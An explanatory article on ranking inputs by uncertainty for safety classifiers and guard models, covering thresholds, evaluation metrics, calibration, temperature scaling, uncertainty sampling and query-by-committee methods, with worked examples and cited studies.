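# Finding the inputs a classifier handles worst: hard-example mining and the review of borderline cases

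## Scores, thresholds and the kinds of difficult input

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and it always does worse on some inputs than on others. Hard-example mining searches labelled data for the inputs a model handles badly, usually so that training can concentrate on them. A closely related practice searches live traffic for borderline cases, whose correct label is in doubt, and passes them to human reviewers. Both need a way to rank inputs by how likely the model is to be uncertain or wrong.

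Safety classifiers rely heavily on such rankings. They screen posts on a platform, or messages to and from an AI model, for violations of a written policy. Violations are rare, the policy never covers every case, and there are far more messages than anyone could read.

### From a message to a decision

A classifier that screens messages for harassment passes the text through a neural network, which outputs a single number z that can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z to a score between 0 and 1. For example, a z of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −4 becomes 0.02. People read this score as the model's estimate of the probability that the message violates the policy. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the messages scored 0.8 do violate it. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) used classifiers of this type to score toxic comments in *Measuring and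 Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*.

Guard models, which are safety classifiers built from a language model, get their score differently. Google's ShieldGemma team, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), trained one to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text breaks a stated rule. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the score compares two of those probabilities:

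score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has probability 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. The team's full formula has two more settings, a temperature that sharpens or flattens the contrast and a constant that pulls the score towards 0.5, but the team left both neutral in its main evaluation. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". As *TWGuard* (2026) points out, it doesn't provide a score, so anyone who wants a ranking must first recover the probability of that first word.

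A threshold turns the score into a decision. The system acts on any input that scores above it, for example by blocking the message. The usual default is 0.5, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adopts as a representative value for comparing guard models, but developers can choose another value. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter for harmful prompts, uses 0.25, which its developers chose after checking validation data. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models describes both a yes/no flag and a score for each category of harm, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic block. It also warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration when the underlying model changes.

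### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 10,000 messages come in, 100 of them violate the policy, and the classifier flags 180, of which 80 are real violations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not violate it | 100 | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of violations the classifier catches (80 of 100, or 0.80). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80 of 180, or 0.44). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags (100 of 9,900, or about 1%). Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct (9,880 of 10,000, or 98.8%).

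That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that flags nothing is right about all 9,900 harmless messages and so has an accuracy of 99%. Accuracy above 99% is also weak evidence that a classifier works well. Raising the threshold so that the classifier flags only 90 messages, 60 of them violations, increases accuracy to 99.3% but doubles the number of missed violations from 20 to 40.

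Real violations can be much rarer than one in a hundred. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), on an earlier OpenAI moderation classifier, reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At 0.04%, a classifier with the recall and false-positive rate of the worked example would flag about 104 prompts in 10,000, and three of those would be violations. Many papers on guard models therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.57 in the worked example). *CHILLGuard* (2026), on a guard model for Chinese, gives the imbalance of safety data as its reason for preferring F1 to accuracy.

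F1 also depends on how common violations are in the test set, because precision does. *Reflex-Guard* reports a precision of 95.2%, a recall of 95.9% and an accuracy of 95.4%. These figures imply that about half the test prompts were harmful and that the false-positive rate was about 5%. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of roughly 16%.

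Two other measures evaluate the whole ranking without fixing a threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random violating message scores higher than a random harmless one. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A random ranking gets an AUROC of 0.5 but an AUPRC equal to the share of violations in the data, so AUPRC values are hard to compare across categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists AUPRC values from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, measured when the model came out in 2024. Some of that gap may reflect how many violations each category had in the test set.

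McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not the better measure when violations are rare, contrary to a common claim. Suppose a harmless message is ranked just above a violation, and the two are swapped. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair sits in the ranking, but AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top. A developer who picks models by AUPRC therefore gives little weight to moving low-scoring violations up the ranking, which is the improvement that matters most when a missed violation does more harm than a false alarm.

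Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. People mostly use it to compare human labellers, but it also works on the table above. Chance agreement there is 97.2%, so the observed agreement of 98.8% gives a kappa of 0.57, while the classifier that flags nothing gets 0.

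### Four meanings of "handled worst"

None of these measures picks out individual messages. "The inputs the classifier handles worst" could also mean at least four different things. Two of them can be identified for any message, while the other two require a labeled message.

With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier might give the message "If he turns up at my door again I'll be ready for him" a score of 0.48. The message could be a threat, or it could come from someone who is frightened, and slightly different wording would change the decision. Nearness to the threshold is the easiest sign of trouble to compute, because it needs only one model, one score and no label. Many methods instead measure the distance from 0.5, where the score is least decisive. The two measures are the same only when the threshold is also 0.5. If the threshold is 0.25, the system only just flags a prompt that scores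 0.27, even though that score leans fairly clearly towards "harmless".

In the message "fresh glimmers in, message me for the menu", "glimmers" is this month's slang for some drug. Three models, trained on the same data from different random starting points, score the message 0.10, 0.55 and 0.92. The average is 0.52, much like the score for the message about the door, but here the wide spread reveals the problem. The training data didn't make clear what the word means, so the models handle it differently. Researchers call such a group of models a committee. Measuring its disagreement takes several times the computation but still requires no label. Models trained on the same data may also share the same mistake, in which case they won't disagree.

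Loss is the number that training minimises, and computing it requires a label. For a classifier it is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the labelled class. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 3.5 when p is 0.03. Suppose a labeller has mistakenly marked "Happy birthday, you old devil" as harassment, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.03. The loss of 3.5 puts the message at the top of any list of hard examples ranked by loss, although the model was right. This problem is common. *Dataset Cartography* (2020), which mapped four datasets by how a model's predictions behaved during training, found that the hard-to-learn examples often corresponded to data errors.

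A confident error is a wrong prediction with a score far from the threshold. Suppose a stranger writes, "Lovely photo of your daughter outside her school. Same time tomorrow?" Every word is friendly, and the classifier gives the message a score of 0.03. If a labeller correctly marks it as harassment, its loss is 3.5, the same as the birthday greeting's, so someone has to reread both messages to tell them apart. Live traffic has no labels, so the loss can't be computed, and ranking by uncertainty puts the message near the bottom, among thousands of harmless ones.

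A classifier can also be confidently wrong about harmless text. Markov and colleagues report that early versions of their classifier rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The move to guard models does not seem to have fixed the problem, since *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that they tend to be overconfident.

Kivlichan and colleagues treat uncertainty as a detector of the model's mistakes. Its precision is the share of uncertain predictions that are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong predictions that are uncertain. A confident error is therefore a miss, and a correct but uncertain prediction is a false alarm.

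### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

The door message and the "glimmers" message both average about 0.5, but they need different remedies. A few hundred labelled messages containing "glimmers" would settle what the word means, but adding as many messages like the one about the door might not help, because reasonable labellers would disagree about them.

Data uncertainty remains however much training data there is, while model uncertainty comes from too little relevant data. Kivlichan and colleagues trace data uncertainty to raters who understand a comment or the guidelines differently, and model uncertainty to things like new words and misspellings that the training data lacked. Researchers more widely call the two "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them with a coin toss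 and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the question about the word. They also show why a single score cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. After averaging over the possibilities, the probability of heads is 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin we know nothing about.

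The line between these kinds of difficulty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. For a safety classifier, the second measurement might be the rest of the conversation. If the model can see what "he" did last week, the door message may no longer be ambiguous, but the model then needs more training data to learn how to use the context.

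Results also depend on the policy that defines the labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from the Qwen Team with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. Users can count such content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a public test set of prompts, the largest version gets an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public test set, it gets 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The model is the same in each case, so the differences come from where the line between safe and unsafe falls in each test set. More training examples would not make one mode right for both.

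Some researchers think the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is seriously flawed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual view contradicts itself and proposes a replacement. The position paper *Position* (2025) considers a case where only two candidate models remain, each completely sure of the opposite answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still in the running. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty caused by ignorance remains after any amount of data from normal use, even though a single observation of another kind would remove it. A rough parallel is a code word that never appears in ordinary messages. Reading a million more of those messages wouldn't reveal its meaning,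 but asking an investigator one question would.

These objections are serious for anyone hoping to split a score into two exact parts. They matter less to a developer with a labelling budget, who needs only a rough idea of whether more labels for messages like this one would change the prediction. Going by the 2026 result, though, those labels have to be for the right messages.

### What a ranking is for

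One use is choosing which messages to label. Unlabelled messages are plentiful, but labelling them is expensive, and at the rate Markov and colleagues observed, about four in 10,000 random prompts would involve self-harm. In active learning, the current model helps to pick the messages that people label next, and the next model is trained on the enlarged set. OpenAI's developer information still lists active learning among the methods used to build the training data for its current moderation model.

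A ranking can also be used to change which examples training emphasises. Training examples have labels, so their loss can be computed. Focal loss, which Kivlichan and colleagues tried on toxic comments, reduces the contribution of easy examples so that difficult ones count for more. If the mislabelled birthday greeting is in the training data, focal loss pushes the model harder towards the wrong label.

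The remaining use is routing live cases to people. Kivlichan and colleagues studied a system in which human moderators review a fixed number of top-ranked comments and the model classifies the rest. They compared ranking by toxicity score with ranking by uncertainty, and uncertainty did better across a variety of models and review capacities. They made the generous assumption that the moderators are always right.

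A ranking that works well for one of these jobs may work badly for another. The door message should go to a reviewer, because somebody has to decide what to do with it, but training on it would improve the model little. The "glimmers" message is worth sending to both reviewers and labellers. A ranking by uncertainty would send the message about the school photo, which scored 0.03, to neither. To allow for confident mistakes like this, the ShieldGemma team chose for labelling 10% of the examples that the model had scored with confidence, as well as those with scores nearest 0.5.

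## Ranking inputs by one model's score

The simplest ranking by uncertainty uses a single model. The classifier assigns class probabilities to every input, a formula converts them into a measure of uncertainty, and the most uncertain inputs come first. Three formulas are common. In each, p₁ is the probability of the most likely class and p₂ is that of the second most likely.

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁. A high value means doubt.
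- Margin is p₁ − p₂. A low value means doubt.
- Entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, summed over all classes. A high value means doubt.

A safe/unsafe classifier with score s assigns probabilities s and 1 − s to the two classes. Least confidence is 0.5 − |s − 0.5|, the margin is 2|s − 0.5|, and entropy falls steadily as s moves away from 0.5 in either direction. All three depend only on the distance from 0.5, so they rank the inputs in the same order from most to least uncertain.

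With three classes they can disagree. Suppose a guard model with the labels "unsafe", "controversial" and "safe", like Qwen3Guard, gives two messages these probabilities, in that order:

| | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | the second |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.10 | the first |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 1.09 | the second |

The margin is small when the top two labels have similar probabilities. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over all the labels (its maximum for three labels is 1.10). Which of these matters depends on what the system does with the labels. In Qwen3Guard's strict mode, "controversial" counts as unsafe, so the first message has a 0.99 probability of a label that leads to a block, and ranking by margin selects a message whose treatment is hardly in doubt. In loose mode, only "unsafe" leads to a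 block. The probability of a block is then 0.50 for the first message and 0.40 for the second, so the first message, which ranking by margin selects, is the better one to review. It is usually safer to first add up the probabilities of the labels that lead to each action, then rank the messages by these totals as a two-class problem.

### Lewis and Gale's headlines

Uncertainty sampling for text dates to Lewis and Gale's *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994). They wanted to train classifiers for news topics so rare that a random sample of a few hundred texts might contain no examples. The existing alternative to random sampling was to label the texts the classifier scored highest. This method finds examples, but it tends to return redundant ones and works less well as the classifier improves.

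Their data were 371,454 Associated Press headlines from 1988 to early 1993, with 319,463 for training and the rest for testing. They defined ten topics, each covering between 0.07% and 0.49% of the training headlines. A run started with three headlines on the topic. The classifier trained on those, scored all the others and picked four more: the two closest to 0.5 from above and the two closest from below. Identical headlines get identical scores, so taking two from each side meant that copies of one headline could fill at most half of a normal batch. The program looked up the four labels, retrained and repeated the process 249 times, which brought the total to 999 labelled headlines. Lewis and Gale did ten such runs per topic. Five of the topics show the range of average F1 scores:

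| Topic | 999 labels, by uncertainty | 999 labels, by highest score | All 319,463 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| nielsens (TV ratings) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| burma | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| hostages | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| quayle | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| tickertalk | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In most cases random sampling needed at least 100,000 labels to match what uncertainty sampling achieved with fewer than 1,000, and in some the ratio reached 500 to 1. The famous 500-to-1 figure overstates the method's advantage, because a better training procedure would have narrowed the gap. On six of the ten topics, training on the 999 chosen headlines gave better results than training on the entire set, which shouldn't happen if the procedure makes good use of its data. Lewis and Gale noticed this and suspected that their procedure kept too many words as features when the training set was large.

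The results also varied from run to run, partly because three unrepresentative starting headlines could delay the search for more examples. The labels came from keywords that the news agency had already attached, so nobody had to make difficult judgements. Some labels were wrong, such as one that counted an obituary of an ornithologist called James Bond as a story about bonds, but the experiment involved no disagreements between labellers. Lewis and Gale used one classifier instead of a committee to reduce computation, and they acknowledged that a single classifier tends to underestimate the true uncertainty.

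### When the system acts at another threshold

Lewis and Gale tested their classifiers at a threshold of 0.5, which is the best choice if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. They also give the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lower expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule gives this threshold:

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

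If missing a threat is three times as bad as blocking a harmless message, the threshold t is 0.25. A message that scores 0.50 is as likely to be harmless as not, but it should clearly be blocked, because the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from blocking it and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from letting it through. For a message that scores 0.26, the two losses are 0.74 and 0.78, almost a tie. Yet a ranking by closeness to 0.5 puts the 0.26 message behind everything that scores between 0.26 and 0.74, all of which the system will block anyway.

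Measuring the distance from t instead of from 0.5 mostly solves this, but the ranking then depends on the scale. With t at 0.25, a score of 0.05 is 0.20 away and a score of 0.50 is 0.25 away, so the first looks more borderline. On the scale of z, the network's output before the sigmoid, the distances are 1.85 and 1.10, so the order reverses. When t is 0.5, the two scales always give the same order because the sigmoid is symmetrical around that point. Calculating a review band from the costs avoids the choice of scale, but it requires scores that are real probabilities.

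### Calibration

The sums above treat a score of 0.26 as a 26% chance, which is only right if the classifier is calibrated. The usual measure of how far it falls short is expected calibration error, or ECE. It starts from the model's confidence in its own prediction, which for two classes is the larger of s and 1 − s. The predictions go into bins by confidence, commonly ten of them, and each bin has a gap between its average confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

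ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence averages 0.95 but only 48 are right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. In the other 40 its confidence averages 0.65 and 26 are right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

A low ECE doesn't show that a classifier ranks messages usefully. If 1% of messages are violations, a classifier that scores every message 0.01 has an ECE of zero but can't rank them. Many studies therefore add two measures that also depend on how well the scores separate the classes. The Brier score is the average of (s − y)², where y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the average of −ln(p), the loss from the previous section. NLL penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does.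 A wrong prediction made with 0.999 confidence adds just under 1 to the Brier total but 6.9 to the NLL total.

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for an overconfident model. It divides z by a constant T before the sigmoid:

new score = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled validation data. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25.

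In the two-class case, this can't change a ranking by closeness to 0.5. A score of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, which doesn't change, and dividing every z by the same positive number keeps their distances from zero in the same order. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same. But with T = 2 and a threshold of 0.25, the system starts to block everything that used to score between 0.10 and 0.25, unless the developer moves the threshold as well.

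With three classes, unlike with two, temperature scaling can change the least-confidence ranking. If a classifier gives one message the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another (0.52, 0.24, 0.24), the first is more uncertain by least confidence because its top probability is lower. After scaling with T = 2, the top probabilities are 0.47 and 0.42, so the second message is more uncertain.

Some calibration methods also add a constant to z, which can reorder even a two-class ranking by uncertainty. For example, if two messages score 0.45 and 0.70, the first is closer to 0.5. Subtracting 0.6 from each z changes the scores to 0.31 and 0.56, so the second is now closer. The order from lowest to highest score stays the same, so the change affects only someone who reviews the most uncertain messages first, not someone who starts with the highest-scoring ones.

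Lewis and Gale fitted both a multiplier and a constant in their classifier, the multiplier to damp exaggerated evidence and the constant to account for how rare the topic was. A developer needs a similar constant after calibrating a safety classifier on a benchmark that is half harmful and then running it on traffic that is 1% harmful. If the benchmark and the traffic are otherwise alike, Bayes' rule implies that the odds of a violation at any given score are 99 times lower in the traffic. A score of 0.80, which meant odds of 4 to 1 on the benchmark, now means a 4% chance. A score of 0.50 means a 1% chance, and a score of 0.99 means a 50% chance. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

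### Confidence from a language model

Developers have three main ways to get a confidence score from a guard model. The first is to compare the probabilities of the possible verdict words, as ShieldGemma does. This takes more work for a guard that also names categories of harm. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* compares conditional, joint and marginal probabilities for Llama Guard's category codes.

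The 2025 paper derives all three from the probabilities of the words the guard generates. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and the code for weapons has a probability of 0.5 after "unsafe", the weapons category has a conditional probability of 0.5 and a joint probability of 0.3. The marginal probability also counts other outputs that include the code, such as one that lists a different category first.

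The second way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The third is to run the model several times with some randomness and count how often it gives its most common answer, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) calls self-consistency. Both work when the provider hides the word probabilities, which is the case for many closed models according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). But both give coarse scores that leave thousands of messages tied. A scale from 1 to 10 has ten levels, and five runs of a two-way verdict can only produce agreement of 3/5, 4/5 or 5/5.

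*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared stated confidence, word probability and agreement over five runs on a moderation task. The test set combines about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Six general-purpose open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, chose between two lettered options (flag or don't flag) and stated a confidence from 1 to 10. Stated confidence was better calibrated than word probability for every model. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, its ECE was 0.086, against 0.195 for word probability. Word probability nevertheless ranked the errors best for all six models. Where it is available, it is therefore the best of the three for choosing which cases to review, even though its raw values are less trustworthy than stated confidence.

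A better-calibrated model can be worse at ranking items for review. In Hu's tests, OLMo-2-7B had a lower ECE than Gemma-2-9B, 0.127 against 0.168. But when Hu set aside each model's least confident half of the items, as if for human review, the error rate on the remaining half was 24.7% for OLMo and 8.4% for Gemma. OLMo had missed 54% of the harmful items, and many of those misses were among its more confident predictions.

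All six models were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions or the order of the items. The highest temperature was for Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless items. At that temperature, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. A single temperature can't correct this model's error because it differed so much between the two classes, with an ECE before scaling of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones.

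Word probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "don't flag", the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, all involving Gemma or OLMo. A model's apparent confidence in a verdict can therefore partly reflect a preference for a letter.

### How well calibrated guard models are

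Liu, Huang and colleagues made the first broad survey of guard models' calibration in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guards, including three versions of Llama Guard, on public benchmarks of prompts and responses. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Calibration was worse on prompts written to get past a model's safety training. On one set of these, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

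Liu and colleagues then tried to recalibrate the scores by fitting each temperature on one small benchmark and applying it to the others, which helped only a little. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu got much larger gains when fitting and testing on two halves of the same pool. The different models may explain some of that gap, but the comparison suggests that the benefit of a fitted temperature depends on how closely the validation data matches the live traffic.

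They also tested contextual calibration, which shifts the scores and needs no labels. It divides each class probability by the probability the guard gives that class for an input with no content, such as a single space. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, and a message that scored 0.005 moves to 0.5. This doesn't seem to remove a bias, since a blank message really is safe.

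Newer guards have not solved the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* compared 13 of them on public test sets in 2026, and the table gives averages for five.

| Guard model | AUPRC | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

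Qwen3Guard is the best of the five at ranking harmful content but has the highest ECE. Llama Guard 4 has an ordinary ECE, but its NLL is above the 0.69 that a classifier would get by scoring every input 0.5, so it must be making some of its mistakes with extreme confidence.

Unlike the other models, the team's own LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the message and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the message is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is z. The team argues that this makes the model account for the whole text instead of reacting to one alarming phrase. That may be why its scores are better calibrated. The team tested the idea directly by using the same weights to predict a verdict word, but reported only AUPRC and F1 for that test, not calibration.

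Some of the measured error comes from a mismatch in policy rather than overconfidence. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard 8B has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.032 on one set of responses and 0.269 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Many of its confident strict-mode verdicts will count as wrong on a benchmark with a narrower policy. ECE figures from different papers are also hard to compare. For WildGuard on the OpenAI benchmark, Liu and colleagues report 33.8% and *Safety Reconstructed* reports 20.6%.

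Hu also ran four dedicated guard models on the *Safety-Flag* items. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, the guards' ECE averaged 0.13, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But the guards weren't consistently better at ranking their errors. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items.

Other researchers try to correct a model's confidence during training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard scores change when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning, especially in smaller models, and that training for consistent scores also improved calibration. *UniGuard* (2026) similarly trains on the same case in several formats, and sets the target for the model's confidence on one format to the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. If a guard's confidence is 0.95 on one format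 and it gives the correct label probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on the other two, the target for the first is 0.50. This teaches the guard to be less confident when its verdict depends on the format, but it can't expose an error that the guard makes in every format.

Inputs are harder to rank by score when the guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which screens text and images. Its verdict probability was at zero or one in 99.8% of cases, so the score barely distinguishes between inputs that received the same verdict. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. The probabilities are likely this extreme because the reasoning has already stated a conclusion, so the probability of the verdict word mostly reflects whether it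 matches that conclusion.

Running the guard repeatedly doesn't help much in finding its errors either. Na sampled the reasoning five times per input and found that two samples led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The guard's F1 on responses was about 77%, so it must have been wrong far more often than its verdict changed, and most of its errors would get the same verdict in every sample.

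Na's own guard skips the reasoning and outputs a score directly. Its ECE was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling, and passing on the least confident half of the cases cut the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. The comparison covers only one reasoning guard and a competitor that Na built, so it doesn't show that reasoning always ruins the scores. But it gives developers a reason to look at the distribution of a guard's scores before planning a review queue around them.

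## Ranking inputs by disagreement among models

Comparing several models can show whether models that fit the training data equally well classify an input differently. A single model's score shows only how close that model is to changing its own classification. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several models on the same labelled examples, then requesting the label of an input that half of them put in one class and half in the other.

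### Why an even split is informative

In the simplest case, every message has a severity between 0 and 1, and the policy forbids everything above an unknown cut-off. Suppose a labeller has marked a message at 0.3 as allowed and one at 0.7 as a violation. The version space is the set of rules that fit all the labels so far, which here are those with a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7. Labelling a message at 0.2 would add no information, because every remaining rule allows it. Labelling one at 0.5 would remove half of the remaining rules whatever the answer, a gain of one bit. At 0.32, 5% of the remaining rules forbid the message and 95% allow it, so the expected gain from its label is only 0.29 bits.

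Nobody can measure the version space of most real classifiers. A committee drawn at random from it can substitute for it, because a message that splits the committee evenly probably splits the whole space fairly evenly.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analysed a committee of two in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. Their algorithm takes random inputs one at a time and, for each, draws two rules at random from those that fit the labels so far. It requests a label only if the two rules classify the input differently. If a share F of the fitting rules classify the input as a violation, the algorithm requests a label with probability 2F(1 − F), which is 50% for an even split and 9.5% for a split of 5 to 95.

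Choosing inputs by disagreement can require far fewer labels than choosing them at random. Suppose the guessing game starts with no labels and every cut-off equally likely. After ten random labels, a rule drawn from the version space has an expected error of 5.6%. After ten labels chosen by a committee of two, the typical error is about 0.1%. Ten labels placed exactly at the midpoints would reduce the error to 0.03%, a level that would take about 2,000 random labels to reach. Random labels become less useful over time because most of them fall where the remaining rules already agree.

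Query by committee has to search through many messages to find one on which its models disagree. At an error of 0.1%, two random rules differ on about one message in 1,000, so the algorithm examines roughly 1,000 messages for every label it requests. Seung and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. It is tolerable where unlabelled messages are easy to obtain and the models take little compute to run.

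Freund and colleagues proved that the savings extend beyond the guessing game. If each requested label is expected to provide more than some fixed number of bits of information, the number of labels needed to reach an error ε grows roughly with log(1/ε), so each halving of the error takes about the same number of additional labels. The number of unlabelled inputs needed grows roughly with 1/ε. They showed that the condition holds for perceptrons, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, provided that the inputs and the possible boundaries are spread fairly evenly and some randomly chosen inputs are labelled first.

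The proof assumes that labels are never wrong and that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. It also assumes that the learner can draw at random from the rules that fit the labels, using roughly the right prior probabilities. Moderation labels violate the first assumption. If two labellers give the same message different labels, no rule fits both, so the version space (the set of rules that fit every label) is empty. Freund and colleagues left noisy labels as an open problem.

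They also describe a case in which information gain is a poor guide, where English and Spanish messages have separate cut-offs. Labeling the message in the middle of the range where the English cut-off could still lie always yields a full bit, so a learner that selects only by information gain could query English messages forever and never improve on Spanish. Drawing candidates at random from the traffic prevents this because, as the English range shrinks, the models rarely disagree on English messages and most queries are for Spanish ones.

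### Vote entropy

With more than two members, a ranking needs a measure of how evenly they split. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, use vote entropy. If V_c of the k members choose class c, then

vote entropy = −Σ (V_c/k) log(V_c/k) / log min(k, number of classes)

The division keeps the result between 0 and 1. With five members and two classes, a 5–0 vote gives 0, 4–1 gives 0.72 and 3–2 gives 0.97. These are the only possible values, so ranking a million messages this way leaves very large groups tied.

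Argamon-Engelson and Dagan illustrate vote entropy with coins of different colours. The task is to predict heads or tails from the colour, and each committee member has its own estimate of the chance of heads. For the red coin, four members estimate 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. These estimates are all close to 0.5, but all four members predict heads, so the vote entropy is 0 and more red flips would probably not change the prediction. For the blue coin, the estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, so the vote splits 2–2 and the vote entropy is 1. A ranking by one model's score would treat the two coins as almost equally uncertain.

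In simulations with 50 and 100 colours, a two-member committee needed fewer labelled flips to reach a given accuracy than training on every flip did, and the advantage grew with the accuracy required. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan also tested committees on tagging English words by part of speech. Every version substantially reduced the amount of labelling needed, and the two-member committee, which has no settings to tune, did very well.

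### The mutual-information score

Vote entropy ignores how confident each member is. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that includes it, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD:

BALD = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

H is the entropy from the previous section, here with base-2 logarithms, so its maximum for two classes is 1 bit.

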